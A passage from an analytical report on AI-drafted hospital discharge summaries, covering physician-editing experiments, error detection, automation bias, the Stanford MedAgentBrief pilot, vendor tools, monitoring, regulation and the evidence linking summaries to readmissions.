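These differences are small, about a tenth of a point. The raters also saw each of the 50 drafts six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognize them. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, editing no longer significantly lowered completeness or correctness. But most of the advantage over handwritten notes also disappeared, and only clinical usefulness remained significantly better. The researchers describe the reviewed notes as noninferior on the other measures, apparently because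 the differences weren't significant, but a nonsignificant difference isn't enough to show noninferiority.

The quality of the drafts probably explains why editing helped so much more in Kyoto. The drafts there came from a small general-purpose model filling in a template, and they left the doctors plenty to fix. The Seoul model was trained on hundreds of the hospital's own notes, the notes were short, and its drafts were already better than what the physicians wrote by hand. An editor has less to fix in a draft like that and more chances to make it worse. Stony Brook's summaries probably belong with the good drafts, since reviewers already preferred them to the doctors' versions. If so, the reason to require review there would be to catch errors rather than to improve the style.

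At NYU, where both texts went through the same editing, the hospitalists rated the results about equal overall. The edited model text was ahead by 1.7 points on a scale from −40 to 40, a difference that could easily be chance. Together, the three experiments suggest that a doctor working from a decent draft produces a document at least as good as one written from scratch, and probably a little better.

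### What a low edit count means

In the main result at NYU, residents changed 31.5 percent of the model's text and 44.8 percent of the physicians' text. Small and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's hospital courses were closer to the standard. Whether that follows depends on what they counted.

The Levenshtein distance, D, is the smallest number of characters that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The researchers divided it by the length of the longer version:

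percentage edited = D / max(length before, length after)

The measure records how much text an editor changed, regardless of the reason. The invented summary of the woman with pneumonia is 283 characters long. Correcting her ramipril dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg takes two characters, so a resident who fixed that dangerous error would have edited 0.7 percent of the text. A resident who left the dose uncorrected but cut the words "because her kidney function had worsened" would have edited about 14 percent and made the summary less useful to her GP.

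The percentage also depends on length. The model's hospital courses averaged 282 words and the physicians' 226, so the same number of changes makes up a smaller share of the model's text. The residents changed 617 characters in the model's version and 782 in the physicians', a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They deleted similar amounts from both, but clearly added less to the model's text (197 characters) than to the physicians' (359).

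One explanation is that the model's text left out less. In support of this, the hospitalists rated the edited model version more complete, by 3 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The model's text had some advantage, because the NYU team had spent six weeks refining the prompt to meet the same four-part standard that the residents were editing toward, while the patients' own doctors had been writing for ordinary use.

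The other explanation is that the residents checked less carefully. A fluent, well-organized draft has few obvious places to start editing, and an omission that nobody notices adds no characters to the count. The ratings also give this some support. The hospitalists judged the physicians' edited text to have fewer confabulations in 26 percent of the comparisons and the model's to have fewer in 9.5 percent, and they saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences in the physicians' favor were slight, and the hospitalists attributed many of the model's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

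Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that drafts may lead hurried clinicians to let through more errors than they do now. That reading is reasonable, but nobody rated the texts before the residents edited them. The model's drafts may have started with many more errors, most of which the residents removed, or with slightly more, hardly any of which they removed. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to count the errors both before and after editing.

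I think both explanations are true. The model's text had fewer gaps to fill, and the residents left some of its mistakes in place. A hospital can easily track automatically how much its doctors edit, but a falling percentage wouldn't prove that the drafts are improving, because the doctors may have stopped reading them closely.

The Seoul physicians also kept much of the model's drafts. The wording of their reviewed notes was closer to the draft (ROUGE-L score of 0.83) than to the note the same physician had written by hand for the same patient (0.69). For five of the six physicians, the draft largely determined what the note mentioned. The sixth rewrote the drafts until they were slightly closer to the handwritten notes.

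### Whether doctors catch the errors

Only the Seoul study followed a known error from the draft to the final note. An audit of the 50 drafts found one hallucination, a statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they had done neither. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

The 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for five out of six is about 44 to 97 percent, and the result covers only one error. The physicians were also unusually well placed to catch it because they had written up the same patient by hand shortly before. A doctor who takes over a ward in the morning and discharges an unfamiliar patient that afternoon does not have this advantage.

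The audit also found omissions in six drafts. Of the 36 handwritten notes for those cases, 21 had left out the same item, and the researchers concluded that the items probably weren't critical to safety. I don't find that very convincing, since audits show that doctors' summaries often leave out important things, such as the plan for the GP. Song and colleagues compared the omissions only with the handwritten notes, so the study doesn't show how many the physicians put back when they edited the drafts.

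Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, directly measured how often clinicians notice omissions in medical summaries. In a preliminary test with 75 reviews, clinicians working without help found 50.4 percent of them. Busy doctors on a ward might well find fewer.

Bedi and colleagues tested a tool that helps clinicians find omissions. A second language model scores each sentence in the record for importance and for whether the summary covers it, and the tool highlights sentences that seem both important and missing. The researchers set the cutoffs on sample records so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of omissions goes unhighlighted. With the tool, coverage of the omissions rose to 79.0 percent, and the reviews took no longer. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3 percent, so the highlighting itself accounted for much of the gain.

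On a private set of discharge summaries, the tool had to highlight 236 of the roughly 360 sentences in the average source record to keep the share of missed omissions under its 15 percent limit. That is about two-thirds of the record, so a doctor might as well read all of it. Hallucinations required much less checking. The tool flagged about eight sentences per summary and caught 95 percent of the sentences that a stronger model had labeled as unsupported. Software may therefore soon do much of the search for invented statements, but finding missing facts still requires someone who knows the case.

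Checking a draft can work very well when errors are easy to see. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that turn speech into clinical notes, reports that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people checked notes made by speech recognition. A misheard word is easier to catch because it often makes a sentence absurd and the doctor remembers what they said. An LLM's mistakes can be harder to notice because they tend to fit the sentence around them.

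### Over-reliance on drafts

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. The clearest medical experiment discussed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, is by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

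Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

I wouldn't apply those percentages to discharge summaries. The radiologists were choosing a category for an image, which is often difficult, whereas a doctor can settle a question about a ramipril dose by looking it up. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a radiologist would expect from a real product. The review raises the plausible concern that fluent text makes people even more trusting, but the studies it covers didn't test this directly.

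The effect of experience seems relevant, because the most junior doctors write most discharge summaries and the least experienced physician in Seoul was the one who missed the invented splint. The Kyoto trial found no statistically significant differences between junior residents and their seniors in how drafts affected time and quality, but it included only six junior residents, so it had little chance of detecting any.

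Outside experiments, doctors don't check everything the AI writes. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI for documentation had a mean verification rate of 70 percent, even though most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Clinicians checked less completely the more they trusted the tools, but those who had seen errors before were more thorough. Leaving some text unchecked may be harmless, because experienced users learn which passages tend to contain errors and read those. The survey can't distinguish this selective checking from carelessness, and it doesn't show that errors ended up in patients' records.

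Time pressure makes editing harder, and the NYU experiment imposed time limits. At 240 words a minute, reading the model's average hospital course takes 70 seconds, which left the residents less than two minutes to check it and type their changes. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Small and colleagues accept that their limits may have been too tight and may have increased the number of errors that residents missed. The limits may also be fairly realistic for a resident with several patients to discharge in one morning.

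Review doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. At UCSF, the model's narratives contained 2.91 errors on average and the doctors' 1.82. If a reviewer removes a share d of the model's errors and adds none, the reviewed draft has fewer errors than the doctor's own text when

2.91 × (1 − d) < 1.82

which means that d has to be more than about 37 percent. A reviewer who caught half of the errors would get the average down to 1.46. This is only a rough guide, since the count treats a misspelled drug and a missing cancer finding alike, and the errors that survive a review are the ones that are hard to see. But it explains how a reviewed draft can be better than a doctor's own summary on average and still contain mistakes that the doctor has signed for.

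On present evidence, doctors' review doesn't reliably remove errors. It probably catches most of the invented procedures and wrong doses that a doctor stops to check, and perhaps half of the omissions. None of the three editing experiments used hospital stays as long as most of those at Stony Brook. A direct test would put known errors into drafts for stays of two or three weeks, give the drafts to the doctors who normally write the summaries, and count how many errors remain when the doctors sign.

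## Use on hospital wards

In 2025, Stanford Health Care in California tried AI-drafted discharge summaries for patients who were still in hospital, with the doctors who would be signing the summaries. The three editing experiments had used invented patients or people who had already gone home. Stanford's drafts came from MedAgentBrief, a tool that its researchers built because, according to the university, nothing comparable was available when they started.

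The pilot ran for ten weeks from August 1, 2025, on a 24-bed general medicine unit with 11 hospitalists, none of them trainees. The software wrote a new draft for each patient every night, and the doctors received the drafts by secure email in the morning. They could use, edit or ignore them.

The tool produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, or about 3.3 per discharge. At one draft a night, the average patient must have stayed only three or four days. The pilot is therefore much better evidence about ordinary short stays than about the stays of one to three weeks at Stony Brook.

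### How MedAgentBrief builds a summary

Imperial's system gave the model all of a patient's notes at once if they fitted. MedAgentBrief goes through them piece by piece. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe three steps:

1. The model writes a first draft from just two documents, the admission note and the latest progress note.
2. It reads the remaining progress notes one at a time, oldest first. It works anything medically important into the draft and tags each new statement with the note it came from.
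3. It checks the draft for statements that the notes don't support. The software then turns the tags into links, so that a doctor can open the source of a statement.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that newer models have since surpassed. Each finished draft contained a one-line description of the patient, a short narrative of the stay and a summary of each medical problem.

For the invented patient with pneumonia, the first draft would cover why she came in and how she was on her last day in the hospital. The second step would add that her doctors stopped ramipril and restarted it at a lower dose. It would add the lung nodule only if a doctor had mentioned the scan in a progress note, because the tool didn't read test results directly.

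Reading the notes one by one takes more computing. A stay with n progress notes needs at least n + 1 requests to the model: one for the first draft, n − 1 for the other notes and one for the final check. Three weeks of daily notes would need at least 22 requests.

Before the pilot, the researchers tested whether the three-step method worked better than a single prompt. They took 30 past patients with stays of 2 to 14 days, and senior physicians picked three facts from each original discharge summary that a good summary had to include. GPT-4o's summaries contained 48 percent of the 90 facts with a single prompt and 65 percent with the three-step method. Every model the team tried improved with the three-step method, but GPT-4o still left out about a third of the essential facts.

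### What the doctors used and reported

The doctors put some AI-written text into 219 of the 384 final summaries, or 57 percent. They also gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. For each of these drafts, they judged how much harm it could have done if nobody had edited it:

| Potential harm | Drafts |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Mild, unlikely to happen | 9 |
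| Mild, likely | 1 |
| Mild, extremely likely | 1 |
| Moderate, likely | 1 |
| Severe | 0 |

Stanford University's article gives the number of drafts with potential for mild harm as 21, which would bring the total to 110. The correct number is 11, so the 21 is probably a typing error.

The doctors chose which drafts to comment on. They gave feedback on 40 percent of the drafts they used but only 7 percent of those they didn't. Some doctors may have ignored drafts out of habit, but if they ignored others because the drafts were bad, most of the worst errors are missing from the count. A hundred drafts are also too few to rule out rare dangers. By the rule of three, a fault that could cause severe harm might still occur in up to 3 percent of drafts.

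The low rate of hallucinations fits the tool's design, since its last step checks for unsupported statements, but no final step checks for missing facts. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) lists three main reasons for the omissions: some events happened after the overnight draft, some laboratory and pathology results weren't in the notes, and the model sometimes failed to identify a detail as important. A hospital could largely fix the first problem by generating the draft when the doctor is ready to write, and the second by giving the model the results. The third depends on how well the model can identify medically important details.

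TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers as writing that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review." But the count includes only omissions the doctors noticed, and unaided clinicians in the test by Bedi and colleagues missed about half. The true share of drafts with an omission is probably above 25 percent, although Stanford's doctors knew their patients and may have done better than the clinicians in that test.

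The one draft rated as moderate harm, the most serious rating in the pilot, was about antibiotics. It correctly recorded that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A primary care doctor could easily read this as one continuing treatment and stop the oral antibiotics too early. Two independent investigators reviewed the case and disagreed with the rating, deciding that the draft posed no risk.

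The pilot also has no comparison for its error rates, because nobody asked the hospitalists to report errors in summaries that colleagues had written without AI. Audits elsewhere have found many omissions in such summaries.

### Perceived and logged time

About two-thirds of the physicians felt that the tool saved them time. Stanford University reports that they felt it saved more than 10 minutes per summary, and TechTarget reports that nearly a third estimated more than 15.

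The EHR's time logs recorded a much smaller change. Of the seven doctors who also had logs from before the pilot, five got faster and two got slower. In the published comparison, median time per summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). TechTarget calls this 2.9-minute difference the average saving, whereas Stanford University describes three minutes as the most any doctor saved.

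If the logs captured the whole job, doctors could not have saved 15 minutes on a typical summary, as they estimated, because the task takes only 10.7 minutes. The researchers think checking and revising a draft felt like less effort than starting from a blank page.

Another possibility is that the logs missed part of the work. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, estimates that she needs 15 to 30 minutes to write a summary, well above the logged median. The logs measured time in the discharge summary itself, but a doctor also has to look through the rest of the record. If a draft saved some of that searching, the doctors would have felt a benefit that the logs didn't fully count.

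The tool may also have added time that the logs didn't record. The drafts arrived by email, outside the EHR, and most were for patients who weren't going home that day. If doctors had spent one minute reading each of the 1,274 drafts, that would have been nearly six minutes for each of the 219 summaries that used the text, twice the logged saving. Some of this reading may have been useful for the day's rounds.

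Even if the saving of 2.9 minutes per discharge was real, it would have totalled less than 19 hours over the ten-week pilot, or about 10 minutes a week for each of the 11 doctors. For short stays, at least, the pilot therefore provides little evidence that AI drafts make doctors faster.

Liang's experience gives somewhat more support to the idea that doctors can write a better summary in the same time. She found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. One draft mentioned a patient's anemia, which wasn't central to the stay but which the primary care team needed to know about. "I didn't save too much time," she said, but she was glad to learn of things she hadn't been fully aware of.

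### Burnout and the missing control group

Ten of the 11 doctors answered questionnaires before and after the pilot. Their average score for work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 1.75 to 1.20 (p = 0.03). The usual cutoff for clinically significant burnout is 1.33, according to epocrates, so the group's average moved from above the cutoff to below it. Two of the ten had higher scores afterwards.

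With so few people, the size of the change is very uncertain: it could be large or barely noticeable. If the p-value comes from a paired t-test, the standard test for before-and-after scores, the 95 percent confidence interval is a fall of about 0.1 to 1.0 points.

The researchers argue that the main benefit is "cognitive offloading rather than clock-time efficiency," meaning that the draft takes over some of the mental work. They may well be right, but their own measure of mental work doesn't clearly confirm it. The average on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, fell only from 57.5 to 52.3, which could be chance (p = 0.3), and three of the ten doctors reported a heavier load than before.

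Every doctor on the unit received the drafts, so there was no control group to show what would have happened without them. The unit may have been quieter in October than in July. Several doctors may have filled in the first questionnaire during a bad month, in which case their scores would probably have improved anyway. The same changes could have affected the comparison of time logs from the pilot with those from the previous four months.

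A randomized trial would deal with these problems by giving the drafts to some doctors and not others over the same weeks. One option for hospitals that have already decided to introduce a tool everywhere is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the tool, but in a random order. Inova Health System in Virginia is extending Epic's Inpatient Insights to 222 clinicians in this way, according to *Generative AI Enters the Hospital* (2026), a conference program from the American Medical Informatics Association.

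Even in a randomized trial, doctors would know whether they had the tool, and those who like it may report feeling less exhausted. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, raises this concern about a randomized stepped-wedge trial of an AI tool. Time logs and error counts are less vulnerable to this bias than questionnaires.

The researchers warn that the benefit for burnout could disappear if hospital managers respond by giving each doctor more patients.

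### Vendor tools and other deployments

After the pilot, Stanford used MedAgentBrief routinely for another six months. It switched the tool off in April 2026 because its EHR supplier was about to introduce a similar one. The supplier appears to be Epic, since *Health systems navigate Epic’s growing AI portfolio*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports the views of Stanford Health Care's chief information officer on the AI in Epic's EHR.

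A hospital might prefer the vendor's product because its drafts appear in the software doctors already use and the hospital doesn't have to maintain it. But the pilot tested the tool that this product replaced, so the pilot's error rates can't be assumed to apply to it.

In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic says its AI helps clinicians complete discharge summaries 20 to 30 percent faster. That is about the same as Stanford's result, a saving of 2.9 minutes from the original 10.7, or 27 percent. Epic also says in the article that more than 85 percent of its customers use its AI in some form, but that figure covers all of its AI tools, not only those for discharge summaries.

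The Groningen hospital has put Epic's tool into live use, giving doctors a draft they can edit. The hospital's blinded reviewers had given the unedited drafts the same total scores as doctors' summaries but trusted the drafts less. In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) followed 21 residents and four physician assistants, who generated 379 drafts in nine weeks.

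Users copied text from the draft in 58.5 percent of admissions, close to Stanford's 57 percent. But the researchers found recognizable AI text in only 29.1 percent of the final letters, so in roughly half the cases where users copied text, they must have rewritten or deleted most of it before the letter was finished. The doctors may have been editing carefully, or the drafts may not have been much use. The hospital's adoption rate is about twice as high if it counts copying instead of recognizable AI text in the final letters.

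In the Groningen survey, 86.9 percent of users said the tool reduced their documentation time, and 91.3 percent wanted to keep using it. These percentages are consistent with 20 and 21 people out of 23. Nadalini and colleagues write that the actual time is still difficult to measure. Given Stanford's experience, users' impressions can't replace that measurement.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of another kind of document, supports the same conclusion. In it, 100 physicians at a large academic hospital used the AI's draft for 58 percent of their replies. Replies that kept a meaningful amount of the draft took 153 seconds, about the same as the 157 seconds for replies written from scratch. Evidently doctors will keep using drafts that don't save them time, perhaps because editing is more pleasant than writing.

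Most other published figures come from surveys or from the people who built the tool. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, 96.8 percent of clinicians in a pilot called the drafts a helpful starting point, according to AMIA's program, but a draft can be a helpful start and still need a lot of work. *MedCT* (2025) describes a system that checks the model against a database of medical terms. Doctors using it at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, reported spending about 40 percent less time on discharge summaries, but nobody compared their estimate with time logs.

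*AI-Generated Discharge Summaries in Clinical Practice* reports less favorable results from the German Heart Center in Munich, where Krefting, Förster and colleagues ran a model on the hospital's own network to draft cardiology letters. Physicians rated the drafts an average of 3.21 out of 5 for overall quality, but only 2.51 when comparing them with letters written by hand. The drafts needed an average of 6.1 corrections, with a range of 0 to 30. Krefting and colleagues conclude that such a system can reduce the documentation burden, particularly in simple cases. Their published results don't include time measurements, however, and doctors still have to check each draft in full because they don't know in advance how many corrections it needs.

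Duke University's health system in North Carolina has used AI for a narrower task on a much larger scale. Its tool writes a discharge note about a patient's social needs, such as housing or food, for the team that helps patients after they leave. DIHI (2026), Duke's health innovation institute, says the tool has produced notes for 13,491 hospitalizations since November 2025 and will save the team an estimated 975 hours a year. That is only two or three minutes per note. Those minutes can add up to half a full-time job when one team handles tens of thousands of notes, but they may not free anyone for other work if they are spread across hundreds of doctors.

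### Who answers for the text

Stony Brook's Fusheng Wang told Spangler that the main remaining challenge is implementation, and a large part of it is deciding who is responsible for what. The hospitals in these pilots all left the final text to a clinician. Mehri and colleagues say that clinicians in Groningen have to review and edit whatever the tool generates before it goes into a letter.

The doctor who signs the letter has very little control over how the draft is produced. At Groningen, Epic controls both the model and the prompt, and the hospital can't switch to another model. If the model regularly omits a certain kind of follow-up request, the doctors can correct each letter but can't fix the cause. A hospital that holds its doctors responsible for the text therefore needs a way for them to report repeated faults, and a contract that requires the vendor to act on those reports.

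A signature also doesn't show how carefully anyone read the draft. In teaching hospitals, where a resident signs and an attending physician co-signs, each could assume that the other has checked it. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, found that clinicians leave some AI text unchecked. Of those surveyed, 44.4 percent used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly for discharge summaries and referral letters. The survey concludes that hospitals should specify how staff must check AI text and monitor whether they do.

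"Review the draft" is too vague to be a useful instruction. With a tool like MedAgentBrief, a hospital could tell doctors to open the source note for every medication change and follow-up arrangement, look at results that aren't in the notes, and read everything staff have written since the overnight draft, because those are the places MedAgentBrief's errors came from. NYU Langone Health, which led the editing experiment with Epic's tool, takes a similar view of training. It stresses in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) that users need to know which types of error AI makes, as well as that it makes them.

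### Monitoring after the model changes

A hospital can test a tool thoroughly in March and be using a different model by June. The March results may not hold for the new model.

Asking doctors to report problems isn't enough to catch a change. At Stanford, researchers sent a feedback form with every batch of drafts but got detailed comments for only about a quarter of discharges. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant at a European university hospital that 1,028 people used over five months for tasks including summaries and note drafting. Users gave less feedback once the assistant was part of the daily routine, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring too.

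Grolleau and colleagues have proposed one method. A doctor names a few facts that a patient's summary must include, and a "jury" of ten language models votes on whether each fact is there. The team compared the jury with a panel of seven physicians using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

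If two raters agree 90 percent of the time and would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. The jury had a kappa of 0.81 on summaries from one version of MedAgentBrief, and a single physician averaged 0.67. The researchers concluded that the jury was noninferior to one physician, with a margin of 0.10.

On summaries from a second version, the jury's advantage was only 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 worse to 0.15 better. The lower end is just outside the margin, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of less than 0.001. The jury is probably about as good as one physician at this task, but the evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests.

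The method is limited as a check on each new draft because it covers only the facts that the doctor listed. A doctor who remembers to list a lung nodule would probably notice if the summary left it out. The more dangerous omission is a nodule that the doctor has forgotten, which the method would not catch.

The method is better suited to testing a model update. A hospital can keep a fixed set of old cases with their essential facts, run the current and new models on all of them, and have the jury count the facts each model leaves out. But the set would have to be larger than Stanford's. With 90 facts, assuming they are independent, a model's score would have to drop by about 14 percentage points before the hospital could be reasonably sure the change wasn't due to chance.

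Epic's vice president of data and research, Phil Lindemann, expects the company to spend more effort on tracking and evaluating its AI than on building it. That is welcome, but a vendor's tests can't cover every hospital's practices. If doctors at one hospital record their plans in a type of note the tool doesn't read, only that hospital is likely to discover the problem.

### Whether the software is a medical device

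A medical device must meet safety requirements before a company can sell it, so a tool's legal category affects how much testing it needs before doctors use it. Mehri and colleagues say that the Groningen tool is not a medical device under current European regulations because it is meant to support documentation, not to guide diagnosis or treatment. This is their own interpretation of the rules, not a regulator's decision.

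The argument is reasonable as far as the tool's purpose goes, since word processors aren't medical devices either, even though doctors write prescriptions with them. But unlike a word processor, the model chooses which facts to include. When it leaves out the nodule or gives the old ramipril dose, it changes what the next doctor knows and therefore what treatment the patient gets.

A commentary in the medical journal *JAMA* made this objection about the United States. According to an undated summary of the commentary by This Week Health, differences between AI-written summaries might influence doctors' decisions, and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) existing safeguards didn't clearly cover the risks of language models. The commentary called for comprehensive testing standards and more explicit FDA regulation.

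US law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, one condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Links from each statement to its source note, like MedAgentBrief's, would help a doctor check the facts in a summary but not find omissions, because an omitted fact has no statement to link from.

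Grolleau and colleagues limited MedAgentBrief to information already in the notes and did not allow it to make new medical recommendations. If a vendor later added a feature that suggested a drug dose or a follow-up scan, the product would be much harder to describe as documentation software, even if it looked the same to doctors.

If regulators don't review a tool, the hospital may be the only independent body that tests it before doctors start signing its drafts. The Stanford researchers wrote that vendors are adding language models to EHRs while "often prioritizing speed over validation." A vendor's tool has replaced the researchers' own, and they now plan to build a system for evaluating vendors' products.

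## Effects on primary care doctors, patients and health outcomes

A discharge summary succeeds if the next clinician acts correctly and the patient understands the plan. The Stony Brook study and the comparisons in San Francisco, Groningen and London assessed only the text of the summaries. Better text can improve a patient's health only if it arrives in time, somebody reads and understands it, it changes a decision, and the new decision prevents some harm.

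### From a better text to better health

Some of the benefit disappears at each step. Suppose a hospital improves all its summaries, and 60 percent of them reach the next doctor before the first visit. The doctor reads 80 percent of those and understands 90 percent of the ones they read. The improvement changes a decision for one in ten of the remaining patients, and one in five of those changes prevents a readmission. The share of all patients who avoid a readmission is then

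0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0086

or about 9 in every 1,000. I made these figures up, but they show how a large improvement in the text could have a small effect on health. Delivering 90 percent of the summaries on time instead of 60 percent would prevent half as many readmissions again, with no further change to the text.

According to CMAJ (2012), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, a 2007 review of 73 studies led by Sunil Kripalani found that doctors had the discharge summary at 12 to 34 percent of first visits after discharge. The lack of a summary affected the quality of care at about a quarter of follow-up visits. Electronic delivery has probably improved these figures since. But in a 2016 editorial, *Timely Discharge Communication*, Hansen and Baker point out that the most complex patients are the least likely to have a summary at their first visit, because they ideally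 see a doctor within a few days. A model that drafts summaries in minutes could help these patients, as long as nothing else delays the document.

A summary that arrives may still go unused. Caleres, Bondesson and colleagues followed the summaries of 115 patients aged 75 or older from 28 hospital wards in southern Sweden, and concluded in *Elderly at risk in care transitions* that the summaries were poorly transferred and poorly used.

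The primary care physicians at Stony Brook expected the model's summaries to be more helpful for planning follow-up. An inexpensive experiment could test whether those summaries lead to better decisions. Researchers could give each doctor one of two summaries of the same patient, ask for a treatment plan, and count how many doctors order the repeat lung scan the patient needs.

### Summaries and readmission

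Most outcome research on doctors' own summaries looks for a direct link with readmission without measuring the steps in between. *Timeliness in discharge summary dissemination is associated with patients' clinical outcomes* (Li, Yong and colleagues, 2013) reports the largest differences, based on 16,496 admissions to a teaching hospital's general medical service. When there was no summary, the readmission rate was 79 percent higher within 7 days (95 percent confidence interval 42 to 124 percent) and 37 percent higher within 28 days (17 to 61 percent). Patients whose summaries took more than a week did no better than patients who had none.

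A larger study by Hoyer, Odonkor and colleagues, *Association Between Days to Complete Inpatient Discharge Summaries With All-Payer Hospital Readmissions*, found a much smaller difference. It analyzed 87,994 discharges from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore in 2013 and 2014. When doctors signed the summary within three days, 15.3 percent of patients had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 16.5 percent when doctors took longer. The odds of readmission, meaning the number of patients readmitted divided by the number not readmitted, were 1.09 times as high for the late summaries (1.05 to 1.14 after adjustment for differences between patients). If lateness caused the whole difference, there would be about one extra readmission for every 90 late summaries.

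The content of summaries may matter too. FierceHealthcare's *To cut readmissions, streamline discharge summary process* describes a Yale study of 1,246 summaries for heart failure patients at 45 hospitals. Readmission was less likely if the hospital had sent the summary to an outpatient clinician, and also if the summary contained more of seven recommended items. The study found no link between readmission and dictating the summary on the day of discharge, although the article opens with the claim that hospitals can reduce readmissions by delivering summaries "promptly."

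Other studies found no link. *Hospital discharge documentation and risk of rehospitalisation* (Hansen, Strater and colleagues, 2011) compared 1,039 readmitted patients with 981 similar patients who weren't readmitted. Sending the summary to an outpatient physician made no detectable difference to the risk of readmission.

van Walraven, Taljaard and colleagues, in *The Independent Association of Provider and Information Continuity on Outcomes*, followed 3,876 patients from 11 hospitals in Ontario for up to six months. For each patient, they calculated the share of follow-up visits at which the doctor had the discharge summary. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, the risk of urgent readmission was 2 percent higher, with an interval from 1 percent lower to 5 percent higher. But the analysis left out anyone who had fewer than two visits before being readmitted, dying or reaching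 the end of the study. Since the typical first visit came ten days after discharge, this rule probably excluded many early readmissions, which a good summary might have had the best chance of preventing.

Letters written for patients had no clear effect on readmission either. In *The impact of discharge letter content on unplanned hospital readmissions* (2024), Adelsjö, Lehnbom and colleagues used 11 items to score the letters of 136 older patients in Stockholm with heart failure or chronic lung disease. The score didn't predict readmission, but only about 25 patients returned within 30 days, too few to detect a modest effect. The scoring was also generous, since a letter got the point for follow-up even if it only mentioned that none was planned.

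### Why an association may mislead

As with incomplete handovers, sicker patients probably have both worse summaries and more readmissions. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both things researchers are comparing.

In a hypothetical hospital, 10 percent of patients with simple stays and 25 percent of those with complicated stays are readmitted, and discharge summaries have no effect on either rate.

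| Stay | Summary | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Good | 400 | 40 |
| Simple | Poor | 100 | 10 |
| Complicated | Good | 200 | 50 |
| Complicated | Poor | 300 | 75 |

Overall, 15 percent of the patients with good summaries are readmitted (90 of 600), compared with 21 percent of those with poor ones (85 of 400). A researcher who ignored the type of stay would conclude that good summaries prevent readmissions.

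Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but hospital data describe illness only roughly. Hansen and colleagues found that, even after adjustment, the odds of readmission were 21 percent higher for patients whose follow-up the hospital had arranged. Doctors probably arrange follow-up for the patients they are most worried about, and the appointments themselves are unlikely to raise the risk of readmission.

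Illness is a less convincing explanation for the Johns Hopkins result. The odds ratio was 1.09 after adjusting for age, severity, other illnesses and length of stay, and each extra day in hospital delayed the summary by only 0.01 days. The adjustment might have missed something, but two other explanations seem at least as likely.

Readmission may itself delay the summary. At Johns Hopkins, 42.8 percent of the readmitted patients came back before a doctor had completed the summary of their first stay. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that the missing summary may have contributed to some of these readmissions, but they also point out that a summary becomes less relevant once the patient is back in hospital. Doctors may then put off finishing it. This delay could also help explain why Li and colleagues found a larger difference at 7 days than at 28.

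Hospitals and teams with prompt discharge summaries may also have fewer readmissions because they are well organized in other ways. Leora Horwitz, who led the Yale research, told CardioExchange's editors in *Low-Quality Discharge Summaries May Have Consequences* (2015) that hospitals with prompt summaries may also check medications carefully and phone patients after they go home. Those habits could reduce readmissions even if nobody read the summary.

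These studies could also underestimate the benefit. Hansen and Baker note that the Johns Hopkins data record when a doctor completed a summary, not whether anyone received, read or used it. If many of the summaries completed promptly went unread, the benefit of reading one could be larger than the difference between the two groups.

*Bridging Inpatient and Outpatient Care*, a review of research published between 2010 and June 2025, argues that late summaries can directly contribute to readmissions. It acknowledges that the evidence is modest and mostly observational. A small effect is plausible, but these studies can't establish it. They also compared doctors' summaries with one another, so they don't show what would happen if a hospital switched to AI drafts.

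### Medication errors and missed tests

Readmission is an insensitive measure of a discharge summary's effect because even perfect communication can't prevent most readmissions. Van Walraven and colleagues cite an older study that judged 94 percent of medical readmissions one month after discharge to be unavoidable. A summary can more directly influence medication errors and missed tests.

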